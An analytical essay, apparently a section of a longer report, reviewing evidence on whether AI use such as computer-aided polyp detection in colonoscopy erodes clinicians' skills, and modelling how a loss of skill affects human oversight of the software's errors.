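Some skills are not worth keeping. AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* reports that Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, no longer knows how to read a map and doesn't mind. He still wants doctors to keep their skills, because AI tools are not always available. In a newsletter, the physician Grover argues that some never-skilling, or failure to learn a skill in the first place, is almost inevitable, and that educators should decide which skills to abandon and which to maintain at a basic level for safety.

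Keyhole surgery is a hard case for drawing that line. Surgeons who operate through small incisions, sometimes with a robot, rarely need to open the abdomen, and those who trained this way may never have become good at it. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry that younger colleagues would be unable to open the abdomen to deal with a complication. Fifteen to 20 years later, he thinks they no longer need to, because improved technology can handle many complications without open surgery.

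The danger of this loss depends on whether people still need the skill, either to take over when the system fails or to check its work. Surgeons do not normally open an abdomen to check keyhole surgery, so open surgery matters mainly as a fallback. Chehade said that surgeons could now avoid it in many complications, but they may still need it in others. A hospital needs someone who can open the abdomen quickly in those cases, but not every surgeon has to be able to do it. His later view is therefore reasonable for a surgeon with an experienced colleague nearby, but much less reasonable for one working alone at night in a small hospital. It is also one surgeon's recollection. Better evidence would compare how patients fare in such emergencies under surgeons with different amounts of experience in open surgery.

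For CADe, the need for a fallback is fairly weak, because a hospital can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy if the software breaks down. The need for checking is much stronger, because the software misses some lesions in normal use and a doctor cannot call in a more skilled colleague to deal with an adenoma that nobody has noticed. The doctor holding the endoscope therefore needs the skill to find what the software misses. That skill would become unnecessary only if the software missed so few adenomas, or ones so hard to see, that even a skilled doctor's search added almost nothing.

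## Studies of whether AI use erodes clinicians' skills

The argument's third premise is that using a system erodes the skill needed to check it. Few clinical studies have measured unassisted performance both before and after a period of AI use. The two most informative both concern computer-aided detection (CADe) in colonoscopy, and their results differ.

### The Polish study

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland started using ENDO-AID, a computer-aided detection (CADe) product. They were in a trial that used the software only on some days, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the centres introduced the software with those from the three months after. They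 excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies, an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28.4%. Afterwards, the rate in unassisted colonoscopies was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for differences between the patients, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors, though it rose for four doctors.

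With computer-aided detection (CADe) on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3% (186 of 734). The doctors found adenomas slightly more often with CADe than without it, but less often than they had on their own a few months earlier.

Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted in Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, called the study by Budzyń and colleagues the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The researchers themselves concluded more cautiously that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unassisted detection.

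### Other explanations for the fall

The mix of patients changed at about the same time as the centres began using the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients who had unassisted colonoscopies were younger (a median of 59 years against 62), which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men (45% against 38%), which makes adenomas more likely.

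Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. They did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) writes that some confounding probably remains.

The results with the software on also suggest a change in the patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same product raised the ADR by about 20%. If the doctors had kept their skill and were seeing the same kind of patients, they should have reached about 34% with the software on, but they reached 25.3%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Alternatively, the doctors may have declined so much that they did worse with the software than they used to do alone, which would be a remarkable effect of three months' use. Chance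 may also have contributed, since the adjusted odds ratio for assisted colonoscopies against the earlier unassisted ones was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.02.

Zhou also points out that the paper does not make clear whether all the later unassisted patients were randomly assigned. If staff had booked higher-risk patients on days when the software was on, the unassisted ADR would have fallen without any loss of skill. But this can't fully explain the drop, because the ADR for all the later colonoscopies, with and without AI, was 24.0%, well below 28.4%.

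The study also has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the endoscope out, so the doctors may have hurried. They were doing many more diagnostic procedures, which could have rushed them, but the suspension of the screening programme had also taken work away. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, similarly warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

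#### Which lesions and which doctors

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises a different objection, that a genuine loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in adenomas per colonoscopy or in advanced adenomas. The first part of this objection is weak, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, as the ADR did. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071), which is not evidence that nothing changed.

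The doctors found advanced adenomas at about the same rate before and after the change (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), and they found six cancers before it and eight after. But they could still have lost skill at finding only the less obvious lesions. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* that cancers and large polyps are much easier to find than small ones.

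Siddique also concludes from the study that the best performers declined the most. The two centres with the highest initial ADRs, 39.7% and 29.4%, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points, while the other two fell by about 4 points and 1 point. Part of this pattern is probably regression to the mean, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. An unusually high rate over three months is often partly due to chance, so it will tend to drop back. This may explain why some centres fell further than others, but it does not explain the fall in the overall rate well, because the researchers did not choose the centres for their high rates.

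The fall was also concentrated in a few doctors. The five women's ADR dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. The five women account for about two thirds of the missing detections. There is no obvious reason why a doctor's sex should matter, and a change in the patients referred to those five could have moved the overall result considerably.

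#### If AI was the cause

Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice was probably not the reason. The doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies without the software, compared with 795 in the earlier period. Skills built over decades would not normally fade in three months with that much practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that over-reliance on AI makes clinicians less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in effort or habit rather than deskilling in the strict sense, and it might disappear within a few sessions.

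Two letters to the journal offer versions of this idea. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when CADe was on. They infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter has the same title as the Polish paper, describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and attend more to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. The Polish study did not measure where doctors' attention went, so it does not support their claim that this is already happening.

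In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues' letter, three members of the Polish study's team described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for high-quality trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

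Every doctor went through the same three phases in the same order, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each. They worked without CADe in phase 1, with GI Genius in phase 2, and without CADe again in phase 3. The researchers expected the software to improve detection and hoped the improvement would last after doctors stopped using it. They analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

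| Doctors | Phase 1, before CADe | Phase 2, with CADe | Phase 3, after CADe | Odds ratio, phase 3 against phase 1 (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group's detection differed significantly between phases 1 and 3, so Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they had observed neither deskilling nor improvement.

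Most of the less experienced doctors' apparent lasting gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, came from a change in how many colonoscopies each doctor did. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 in phase 3, and all three had below-average detection rates to begin with, so colonoscopies by colleagues with higher rates made up more of the total. If each doctor had kept the same rate as in phase 1, the group's rate would still have risen to about 35.8%. This is why the odds ratio, which accounts for differences between doctors, is so close to 1.

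That result is also harder to interpret than the one for experienced doctors, because doctors early in their careers should be improving. On average, the less experienced group's phase 3 procedures took place 17 months after those in phase 1. If they would normally have improved in that time, CADe could have done some harm even though their results stayed flat. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time itself, but some doctors contributed so few late procedures that a modest effect would be easy to miss.

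### Comparing the two studies

The experienced doctors started from almost the same figure in both countries (28.4% and 28.3%), which makes the results look more comparable than they are.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer, of any size | At least one polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger |
| Unassisted performance measured | While the doctors still used AI on other days | After CADe had been removed |
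| Software | ENDO-AID | GI Genius |
| Change | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% CI) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The studies' different measures could explain much of the difference between their results. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, which a less careful search is most likely to miss. If CADe made doctors worse only at finding tiny adenomas, the decline would appear in the Polish figures but not the Norwegian ones. The steady rate of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation. Such a loss would matter less to patients than the ADR alone suggests, because large polyps are more dangerous than tiny ones. However, the Norwegian measure includes sessile serrated lesions, polyps that can also lead to cancer but are not counted in the Polish ADR. It also depends on each doctor's estimate of polyp size, and these estimates vary.

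Pedersen and colleagues prefer timing as the explanation. The Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using CADe. Perhaps AI reduces unassisted detection, but the effect wears off after doctors stop using the software. That would again suggest a habit more than a lost skill. The Norwegian trial could easily have missed a brief drop in detection because it reported one figure for the whole of phase 3.

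The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied very little on the software. Their detection did not rise when it was on, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who largely ignore a tool have little reason to get worse after using it, so the trial is weaker evidence about doctors who depend on CADe.

Because all the Norwegian doctors went through the phases in the same order, the study can't distinguish the effect of CADe from the effects of anything else that changed over those years. For example, 61% of the experienced doctors' patients had symptoms in phase 1, compared with 68% in phase 3. The Polish before-and-after comparison has the same weakness. Neither study included a group of doctors who never used AI, which is the most direct way to separate its effect from other changes.

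#### What the confidence intervals allow

For experienced doctors, the Norwegian interval of 0.76 to 1.12 is consistent with a detection rate as low as about 23% or as high as about 31% after the change. The trial found no significant change in detection, but it did not rule one out. The Polish interval, applied to a starting rate of 28.4%, is consistent with a fall to between about 17% and 26%.

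The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so both are compatible with a real fall in ADR of roughly two to five percentage points. If each point lost goes with a 3% rise in the cancers that appear after a clear colonoscopy, a fall of that size would mean about 6% to 15% more of these cancers.

Each study used its own measure. The Norwegian study's 95% interval excludes a lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The Polish study's 95% interval excludes the possibility of no change, but it accounts only for chance, so a change in the patients could still explain the result.

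The true effects in two studies may differ even when their intervals overlap. If the true effect were the same in both countries, a gap between the results at least this wide would arise by chance about 7% of the time. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the effects differed. The results suggest that a few months of CADe use is unlikely to cause a large and lasting loss of skill, but a small or temporary loss is quite possible.

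Neither study covers the situation that matters most for the AI Act, in which a doctor uses the software in every procedure for years. The Polish doctors used it about half the time for three months. The experienced Norwegians used it in every procedure in phase 2, but averaged only about 180 procedures each in that phase.

### Other clinical evidence

In a longer study from Japan, Okumura and colleagues tracked doctors' adenoma detection over three years of work both with and without CADe. Detection without CADe did not decline, and doctors who already found many adenomas seemed to improve. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), the team suggested that these doctors may have learned from the software and applied that skill when working without it.

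This is encouraging because the doctors alternated between assisted and unassisted colonoscopies, as the Polish doctors did. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The patients examined with and without CADe also seem to have differed. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of those examined without it and 0.7% of those examined with it, mainly because of unmeasured differences between the groups, according to the reply. The reply also cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which found that using CADe in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

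There is very little evidence outside colonoscopy. Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, appraised nine main studies of AI and diagnosis, which did not include the Norwegian trial published in June. Only the Polish study measured unassisted performance after a period of AI use, and Sánchez classed it as a signal that still needs testing. None of the nine retested physicians' own diagnostic reasoning after months of using a language model, or pathologists' own reading of slides after months of using AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* finds no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans.

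One trial measured what physicians could do after losing access to a language model, but the task was research rather than diagnosis. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians*, some physicians had ChatGPT to help them complete a medical AI project, and 87.5% of them finished, compared with 25% of the control group. Two weeks later, 41.2% of those who had succeeded completed a new project without a language model. Some had evidently learned a good deal, but more than half could not complete the second project unaided.

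Experiments outside medicine show that unassisted performance can drop quickly. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did better while it was available, but once it was gone, they solved fewer problems than the control group and seemed to skip more. They had used it so briefly that they had hardly had time to forget how to work with fractions, so reduced persistence is a likelier explanation. Something similar could have happened to the Polish doctors on days without CADe.

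### Learning a skill with AI present

For trainees, the concern is that they might never learn a skill at all (never-skilling). The best-known experiment on this comes from the AI company Anthropic and concerns programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and half also had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Both groups had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

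The engineers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). Those who used the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions that asked the engineers to find and explain errors in code. This is the most worrying result for human oversight, because overseers have to find errors. Shen and Tamkin think that the control group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

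How participants used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Twelve mostly let it write or repair their code, and their subgroups averaged between 24% and 39%. Another 12 asked it for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions, and their subgroups averaged between 65% and 86%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

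The experiment tested what people remembered minutes after a single short session, so it provides little evidence about skills that take years to build. The programmers could also ask the AI questions, but a trainee endoscopist cannot ask CADe anything, and it marks a polyp without explaining why.

Other experiments on learning have had conflicting results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI while studying raised scores on a later test without AI, and that the gain remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, across several such experiments, people who ask AI for explanations or hints tend to keep what they learn, while people who ask for answers tend not to. As with the programmers, this evidence comes mainly from participants who chose for themselves how to use AI.

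The longest follow-up comes from schools. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After they adopted AI, their homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences may have contributed to these changes.

#### Medical trainees

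Experiments with medical trainees have mostly found that AI helps them learn.

- In a small randomised study that *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reviews, 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, close to the 54 of those taught by an expert and well above the 38 of those who studied alone.
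- In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), trainees taught with an AI system detected 68% to 72% of clefts over four rounds of exams, against 55% to 63% for those taught in the traditional way. These exams reused the same 200 cases, which may have rewarded memory as well as skill.
- *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* randomised 45 first-year residents. The most successful group used ChatGPT but also spent an hour a week with a physician who corrected its answers.

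These results do not contradict the programming experiment, because in most of them AI served as a teacher and the trainees' only goal was to learn. The programmers had to finish a job as fast as they could, with a tool that could do it for them, which is closer to the position of a trainee on a busy hospital list. A hospital could therefore have excellent AI-based teaching and still produce doctors who cannot work without AI, if they do all their real cases with it.

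The closest clinical evidence on never-skilling comes from the less experienced Norwegian doctors and from Orzeszko and colleagues' trainees, and neither study found harm. But the Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and worked without CADe in phase 1. A stronger test would compare doctors who trained with CADe from their first procedure with doctors who trained without it.

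### Surveys of fear

In surveys, clinicians' worry about skill loss goes far beyond the loss that researchers have so far been able to measure. Most physicians and nurses in the US survey that Lenharo reports were worried. In the trial of physicians who used ChatGPT for research, 42.6% of participants feared repeating information without understanding it, and 40.4% worried about encouraging lazy thinking.

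Such answers can show what clinicians want from training or from their employer. They are poor evidence of what has happened to anyone's skill, because people judge their own abilities badly. A doctor may lose a good deal of skill without noticing, or worry despite having lost none. The accountants who lost their grasp of depreciation did not notice until they no longer had the software. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, participants with access to AI did better on the test but did not rate their own knowledge any higher than the other participants did.

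## Can an overseer with eroded skill still catch errors?

Losing a skill weakens oversight only if the overseer needs that skill to catch the system's errors. The argument's second premise is that overseers do need it. Simple arithmetic shows how much a given loss would matter and why that depends so heavily on which errors the system makes.

### Errors that get past both

The share of lesions that get past both the computer-aided detection (CADe) software and the doctor is:

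> surviving errors = system's miss rate × (1 − overseer's chance of catching a miss)

Suppose a hospital's patients have 1,000 lesions in total and the software finds 90% of them, leaving 100 unmarked. Without help, a skilled doctor finds 80% of lesions and a deskilled one finds 63%. These numbers are illustrative, but the drop from 80% to 63%, about a fifth, is proportional to the fall in unassisted detection in the Polish study. The example assumes that the doctor accepts every correct mark, and that the doctor and the software make their errors independently.

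| Who searches | Lesions missed with the software on | Lesions missed with the software off |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled doctor | 20 | 200 |
| Deskilled doctor | 37 | 370 |
| Software alone | 100 | – |

The deskilled doctor misses 37 lesions with the software, while the skilled doctor misses 200 without it. The software would have to be unavailable nearly half the time before patients did better with a skilled doctor who never used it. On these numbers, deskilling is not a reason to give up the software.

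Deskilling weakens the safeguard but does not remove it. The deskilled doctor still catches 63 of the software's 100 misses, but lets through 37 instead of 20. When the software is off, another 170 lesions go undiscovered.

The hospital might never notice the difference. Detection rises from 80% to 96.3% when it introduces the software, which looks like a success, but that figure doesn't show that the rate would have been 98% if the doctors had kept their skill. Better software could make up the loss, but it would have to find about 94.6% of lesions for the deskilled doctor and the software together to reach 98%, and it wouldn't help on days when it was off.

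### Lesions that are hard for both

The 80% in this example is the doctor's success rate on all lesions. Oversight depends on the doctor's success rate on the lesions the software missed, which may be hard for people too.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked this out for software that marks suspicious features on mammograms. If the software and the reader search separately, then:

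> chance that both miss = software's miss rate × reader's miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if cases that are difficult for the software tend to be difficult for the reader too, and negative if each tends to find what the other misses. It is zero under independence, which the first example assumed.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 lesions are easy and 200 are hard. The software misses 20 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones, so it still finds 90% overall. The skilled doctor still finds 80% overall, but only 40% of the hard lesions. The table also includes two doctors who have lost different parts of the skill.

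| Doctor | Easy lesions found | Hard lesions found | All lesions found | Software's misses that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 90% | 40% | 80% | 50 |
| Worse at easy lesions | 69% | 40% | 63% | 54 |
| Worse at hard lesions | 90% | 10% | 74% | 74 |

Even the skilled doctor now lets through 50 of the software's misses instead of 20. The doctor who has become worse at easy lesions is almost as good an overseer as before despite losing 17 percentage points of overall detection, while the doctor who has become worse at hard lesions has lost only 6 points but is a much poorer overseer.

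A fall in the adenoma detection rate (ADR) is therefore a poor measure of how much oversight has weakened. If endoscopists in the Polish study lost skill, it was probably in spotting less obvious lesions. But the study compared procedures done with the software off, so it could not show whether the software tends to miss the same lesions.

The overseer's catch rate also has to be measured with the system on, because automation bias can lower it even when skill is intact. Taib and colleagues' breast-screening readers caught 39% of misses when the AI was on. At that rate, 61 of every 100 misses would go uncaught, more than in the first example with the deskilled doctor.

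### False alarms and wrongful overrides

To judge an overseer, a hospital has to count false alarms as well as the errors the overseer catches. A doctor who removed every bump on the bowel wall would catch nearly all the adenomas the software missed, but would also injure many patients.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose assessing overseers with signal detection theory, which separates two aspects of their performance. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily the overseer reports an error given the same evidence, and it works like the software's threshold for showing a mark.

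The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

> d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here, z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose the skilled and deskilled doctors both mistake 5% of harmless bumps for adenomas. The skilled doctor, who catches 80% of adenomas, has a d′ of about 2.5, and the deskilled doctor, who catches 63%, has a d′ of about 2.0. The deskilled doctor could catch 80% again by lowering the threshold, but would then mistake about 13% of harmless bumps for adenomas.

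The adenoma detection rate (ADR) does not measure how doctors handle harmless tissue, so it cannot distinguish a doctor who has become less able to recognise adenomas from one who has become more reluctant to remove doubtful polyps. A test that counts both misses and false alarms can make that distinction, but it needs many cases. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without give d′, a measure of how well someone tells the two apart, a standard error of about 0.25. A hospital that ran such a test before and after the software arrived could easily overlook a fall in d′ from 2.5 to 2.0. Adding 300 more cases without errors would cut the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

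If an overseer can replace the system's output, a false alarm can lead them to replace a correct output with a wrong one. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. Suppose overseers with the same rates reviewed 1,000 outputs from a system that is right 90% of the time, and replaced every output they flagged. They would correct 44 errors and overturn 90 right answers, so accuracy would fall from 90% to 85.4%.

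A higher threshold for intervening would help only slightly. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overseers with this sensitivity do best by intervening only when they are almost certain. They would then correct about 8 of the 100 errors and overturn about 5 of the 900 right answers. The task also gets harder as the system improves. Overrides do more good than harm only if the overseer flags wrong outputs at more than 9 times the rate of right ones when the system is 90% accurate, and at more than 99 times the rate when it is 99% accurate.

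In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how often doctors who diagnose 80% of cases correctly will recognise the errors of an AI that diagnoses 90% correctly. These overall accuracy rates are not enough to answer this. In the first example, a doctor who finds 80% of lesions raises the detection rate of 90% software to 98%, because the doctor misses different lesions and only adds to the software's findings, without removing any.

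In colonoscopy, removing a harmless polyp usually does less damage than leaving an adenoma in place, so doctors can accept several false alarms for each adenoma they catch. A doctor who has lost some sensitivity should probably lower the threshold for removing a polyp, but would think to do so only if aware of the loss.

### Checking without being able to do the work

People often check work they could not have done themselves. A student who cannot integrate a function may still be able to check a proposed answer by differentiating it. If oversight is like this, overseers could lose much of their skill at the task and still catch the system's errors.

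Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics, argues that the skill needed to check work depends on the task. Some checks take little effort and have a clear end. Others, such as judging whether a model's assumptions suit a real problem, take nearly as much skill as doing the work. Osano concludes that students' ability to verify an AI's output independently should limit how much they delegate to it.

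Colonoscopy involves both kinds of check. Judging whether a green square marks a real polyp takes less skill than finding the polyp unaided, but checking an unmarked stretch of bowel takes as much skill as it would without the AI. The second premise is therefore largely wrong about false alarms but right about missed adenomas, which are the more dangerous error.

Osano also explains why the calculator is a misleading precedent. Schoolchildren did not lose their grasp of mathematics when calculators arrived, but they had learned the basics first, and a calculator does a narrow part of the work reliably. CADe also does a narrow job, and today's experienced doctors learned to search before they had it. But unlike a calculator, CADe makes errors within that job and does not flag them.

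Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, directly tested the link between doing a task and checking it. Eighteen people either controlled or monitored a moving display and had to detect changes in its behavior. Those in control detected the changes faster and more accurately. Practice at controlling also made people better at monitoring later, but practice at monitoring did not help them control.

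This supports the idea that overseers draw on experience of doing the task. The support is modest because the participants were learning an unfamiliar tracking task, and the experiment did not examine whether experts become worse monitors after years without practice. In some flight-simulator experiments, people watching an autopilot noticed deviations from the flight path sooner than people flying by hand, perhaps because they had less to do.

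### Knowing how the system fails

Overseers might also make up for lost skill by knowing the system's weak points. A doctor who knows that the software often misses flat lesions can search for those more carefully. In the example with easy and hard lesions, raising the skilled doctor's detection of hard lesions from 40% to 60% would cut the surviving misses from 50 to 34. Finding every easy lesion would cut them only to 48.

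A deskilled doctor may gain more from this knowledge than from general practice, but it tells the doctor only what to look for. Someone who can no longer tell a flat adenoma from a fold will not recognise an adenoma just because the manual lists flat adenomas as a weakness. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue similarly that people working with AI agents need robust knowledge of the field itself to intervene or take over when automation fails. They add that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their specialty, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in a new language.

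Others can help the doctor find the software's weak points. Gaube and colleagues expect developers to check technical performance against benchmarks and specialists to judge individual outputs. A manufacturer could also collect missed lesions from many hospitals and tell doctors what they have in common, but someone would have to find those lesions first because the software cannot.

### Watching the system instead of the patient

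Perhaps a hospital could rely less on each doctor's vigilance and more on statistics about the software. Suppose a few experts re-examined a sample of recorded colonoscopies and noticed that the software often missed a certain type of lesion. If the manufacturer then raised the software's sensitivity from 90% to 94.6%, the improvement would offset the whole loss of skill in the first example.

So a few highly skilled people can partly replace skill in many others, but the arrangement has limits. The experts must maintain the skill that the other doctors have lost. They can see only the parts of the bowel that the original doctor exposed, and their work mainly protects future patients.

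Institutions can deal with outages more easily than with software that has become less accurate without anyone noticing, for example because the hospital has bought new endoscopes. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve for an outage if it has a second automated check or can safely delay the decision, as with a routine colonoscopy. To detect a loss of accuracy, they recommend regularly testing the automated checker by itself on new cases from current work. This would reveal a decline before anyone knew there was a problem, as long as independent experts had established the right answers.

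### Will better systems make the loss harmless?

If the software found 99% of lesions, the skilled doctor in the first example would leave 2 undiscovered and the deskilled doctor about 4, so the loss of skill would hardly matter for patients examined with the software on.

The benefit of better software depends on which cancers it finds. Strigini and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one cancer in ten is difficult, and the software fails to mark 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. Readers who use it miss 18.9% of all cancers. Reducing the software's failures on easy cancers tenfold lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers find easy cancers almost as often without a mark as with one. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.

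In this example, 16.6% of cancers would go undetected even if the software marked every one, because readers sometimes misjudge marked cancers. The surviving-error formula does not count these mistakes. Only better readers could prevent them, and deskilled readers might make more of them.

#### Better checkers, weaker reserves

Better software may also speed up the loss of skill. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff check work using an automated checker that sometimes fails. The staff gradually lose skill, and the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. The table shows their results for three checkers, each after a long period without an outage.

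| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

This organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of undetected errors, but it stops paying for routine practice because extra skill adds too little while the best checker is working. The choice makes sense on average, because over a long period the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the worst. During outages, however, it misses 41.3% if it has the best checker and 23.0% if it has the worst.

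Detection recovers because the organisation starts retraining as soon as the checker fails, but retraining cannot help with errors that come before it takes effect. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to work, they need to start with 37% more skill than the required minimum to stay above it throughout. Accepting more false alarms would help in the meantime. With the best checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lifts detection at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6%.

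Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any workplace. They assume that human expertise adds evidence independent of the checker's, that people recognise an outage when it happens, and that errors are no more common during outages. Cases that are hard for both the person and the checker undermine the first assumption. The second does not fit a missed adenoma, because the doctor receives no warning that the software has failed. The model is therefore better evidence about outages than about everyday oversight.

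#### Learning from failures

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, distinguish an AI's capability, meaning how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, meaning how often it works. In their model, people build skill best alongside a system that mostly works but occasionally fails. Drawing on it, Bauer's *The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates the share of cases that staff must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

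> required share = erosion rate ÷ (learning rate × system's failure rate + erosion rate)

If the learning and erosion rates are equal, staff must work on about 91% of cases themselves when the system fails 10% of the time, and on 99% when it fails 1% of the time. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox and concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from AI.

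These high figures assume that people learn only when the system fails. Bauer also considers the possibility that people learn by actively checking correct outputs, and shows that the required share still rises with reliability unless they learn as much from checking as from failures. But the rise can be trivial. If people learn half as much from checking a correct output as from dealing with a failure, the two shares are about 65% and 66%. An endoscopist who carefully searches the bowel wall presumably learns something even when the software makes no mistakes, so the paradox is probably much weaker for CADe than the headline figure suggests.

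#### Less reason to make the effort

A more accurate system also gives people less reason to check it carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) applies the surviving-error formula to workers who correct an AI's labels. It proves that if their pay depends only on the accuracy of the final labels, the cost of getting them to make any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

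In the first example, raising the doctor's catch rate from 63% to 80% adds 1.7 percentage points to total detection when the software misses 10% of lesions, but only 0.17 points when it misses 1%. A hospital that judged its doctors by their assisted ADR would therefore give them almost no reason to maintain their skill.

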